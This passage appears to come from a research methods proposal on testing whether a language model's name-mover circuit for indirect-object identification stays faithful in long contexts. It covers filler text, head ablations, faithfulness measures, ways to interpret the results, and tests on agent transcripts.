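| Content | 10,000 tokens, 100 other names | Stories, dialogue, error logs, or an instruction to answer with the giver's name |

Filler before the sentence doesn't change the distances within it. A second version could put the filler between the two halves of the sentence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues put it between the groups in a list, so that the name movers must attend over a longer distance.

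Putting the filler first avoids most of the difficulties described above. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so changing the final sentence doesn't affect the filler's activations. The researchers can process the filler once, save its keys and values, and reuse them for every patch to the sentence. Patching each of 1,024 heads at 14 positions then takes about 14,000 short runs instead of 102 million long ones. Matched pairs are also easy to make, because the two prompts can share the same filler and differ only in their names. To see where a head attends when the model answers, the researchers need only the last row of its attention pattern, which has 100,000 of the full pattern's 10 billion entries.

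At each setting, researchers would measure the heads' activity, the effect of ablating them, and the circuit's faithfulness. Activity includes each name mover's attention to "Mary", the token's score relative to those of other tokens, and how much the head's output favours "Mary". Researchers would also need to ablate random heads for comparison. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ablating the selected heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score on one long-context test from 0.55 to 0.08, while ablating random heads changed it by at most 0.05.

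Other heads may also compensate for an ablation. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads to disrupt its answer about Aunt Sally, but needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. Running each ablation with and without fixing the other heads' attention would show how much they compensate.

To test faithfulness, the researchers should replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit only within the final sentence, so that the test doesn't erase the other names. They should also report the raw logit differences. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 0.7 in the full model and from 3.0 to 0.6 in the circuit, the circuit still reproduces 86% of the full model's result, even though both have nearly stopped working.

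### What the results would mean

The measurements have to be read together, because a weaker effect of ablation could mean either dilution or a new mechanism.

| Explanation | Attention to "Mary" | Ablating the circuit's heads | The circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Falls as filler increases, though her score lead holds | Matters less, and the full model also gets worse | Gets worse along with the full model |
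| Another mechanism | May fall or stay the same | Matters less, but the full model still answers well | Fails |
| Changed meaning | May stay high | Still matters, but affects something other than the choice of name | May still match the output |

To confirm dilution, the researchers could set the name movers' attention weights back to their values in the short prompt. If this restores the answer, lost attention was the cause. With dilution, the lost attention should also be spread thinly over many tokens. If most of it has moved to one wrong name, the S-inhibition heads more likely caused the failure.

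To show that another mechanism has taken over in the long context, researchers would need to find it. They could repeat the circuit search there and ablate any new heads at both lengths. Heads that have taken over should matter much more in the long context than in the short one, and they should contribute to the answer even when the original heads are intact. Heads that contribute only after the original heads are ablated are backups. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that runs thirteen search methods and compares circuits with matched baselines, could help check that the result doesn't depend on one search method.

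A change in what the heads' activity means is harder to recognise, because the heads may be as active as before. The researchers could change which name repeats and check whether the heads still suppress the repeated name. They should also examine what the heads do elsewhere in the context. Luger and colleagues found that a head in Haiku known for measuring line width also links the parts of split words and of years, though for years the link is strong only from 1000 to 1986. They report that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. A head that seems to change in a long context may therefore have had all its uses from the start, and its original label may have been incomplete.

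The token a head attends to can also be misleading, because an earlier head may have copied information there. Another head in Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A name mover that seems to attend to filler might likewise be reading a name that another head copied there.

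### Using real transcripts

The researchers can then repeat the test with saved agent transcripts in place of filler. They would cut each transcript at the end of a step and add the test sentence as the next message. Each transcript needs a comparison text of the same length with a similar number of names, so that any remaining difference in the results is more likely to come from the transcript's content.

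A sentence about a shop might seem out of place after hours of coding, and the model could treat it differently for that reason alone. The prompt "When the client and the server started, the server sent a message to the" requires the same computation but uses words that suit a log. Half the prompts should reverse the two roles, because a model might predict "client" just from training on text where servers often reply to clients.

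Shuffling the steps in a transcript would keep nearly all of its tokens and names but make the sequence of events incoherent. If the circuit fails after the original transcript but works after the shuffled one, neither the number of tokens nor the number of names can explain the failure.
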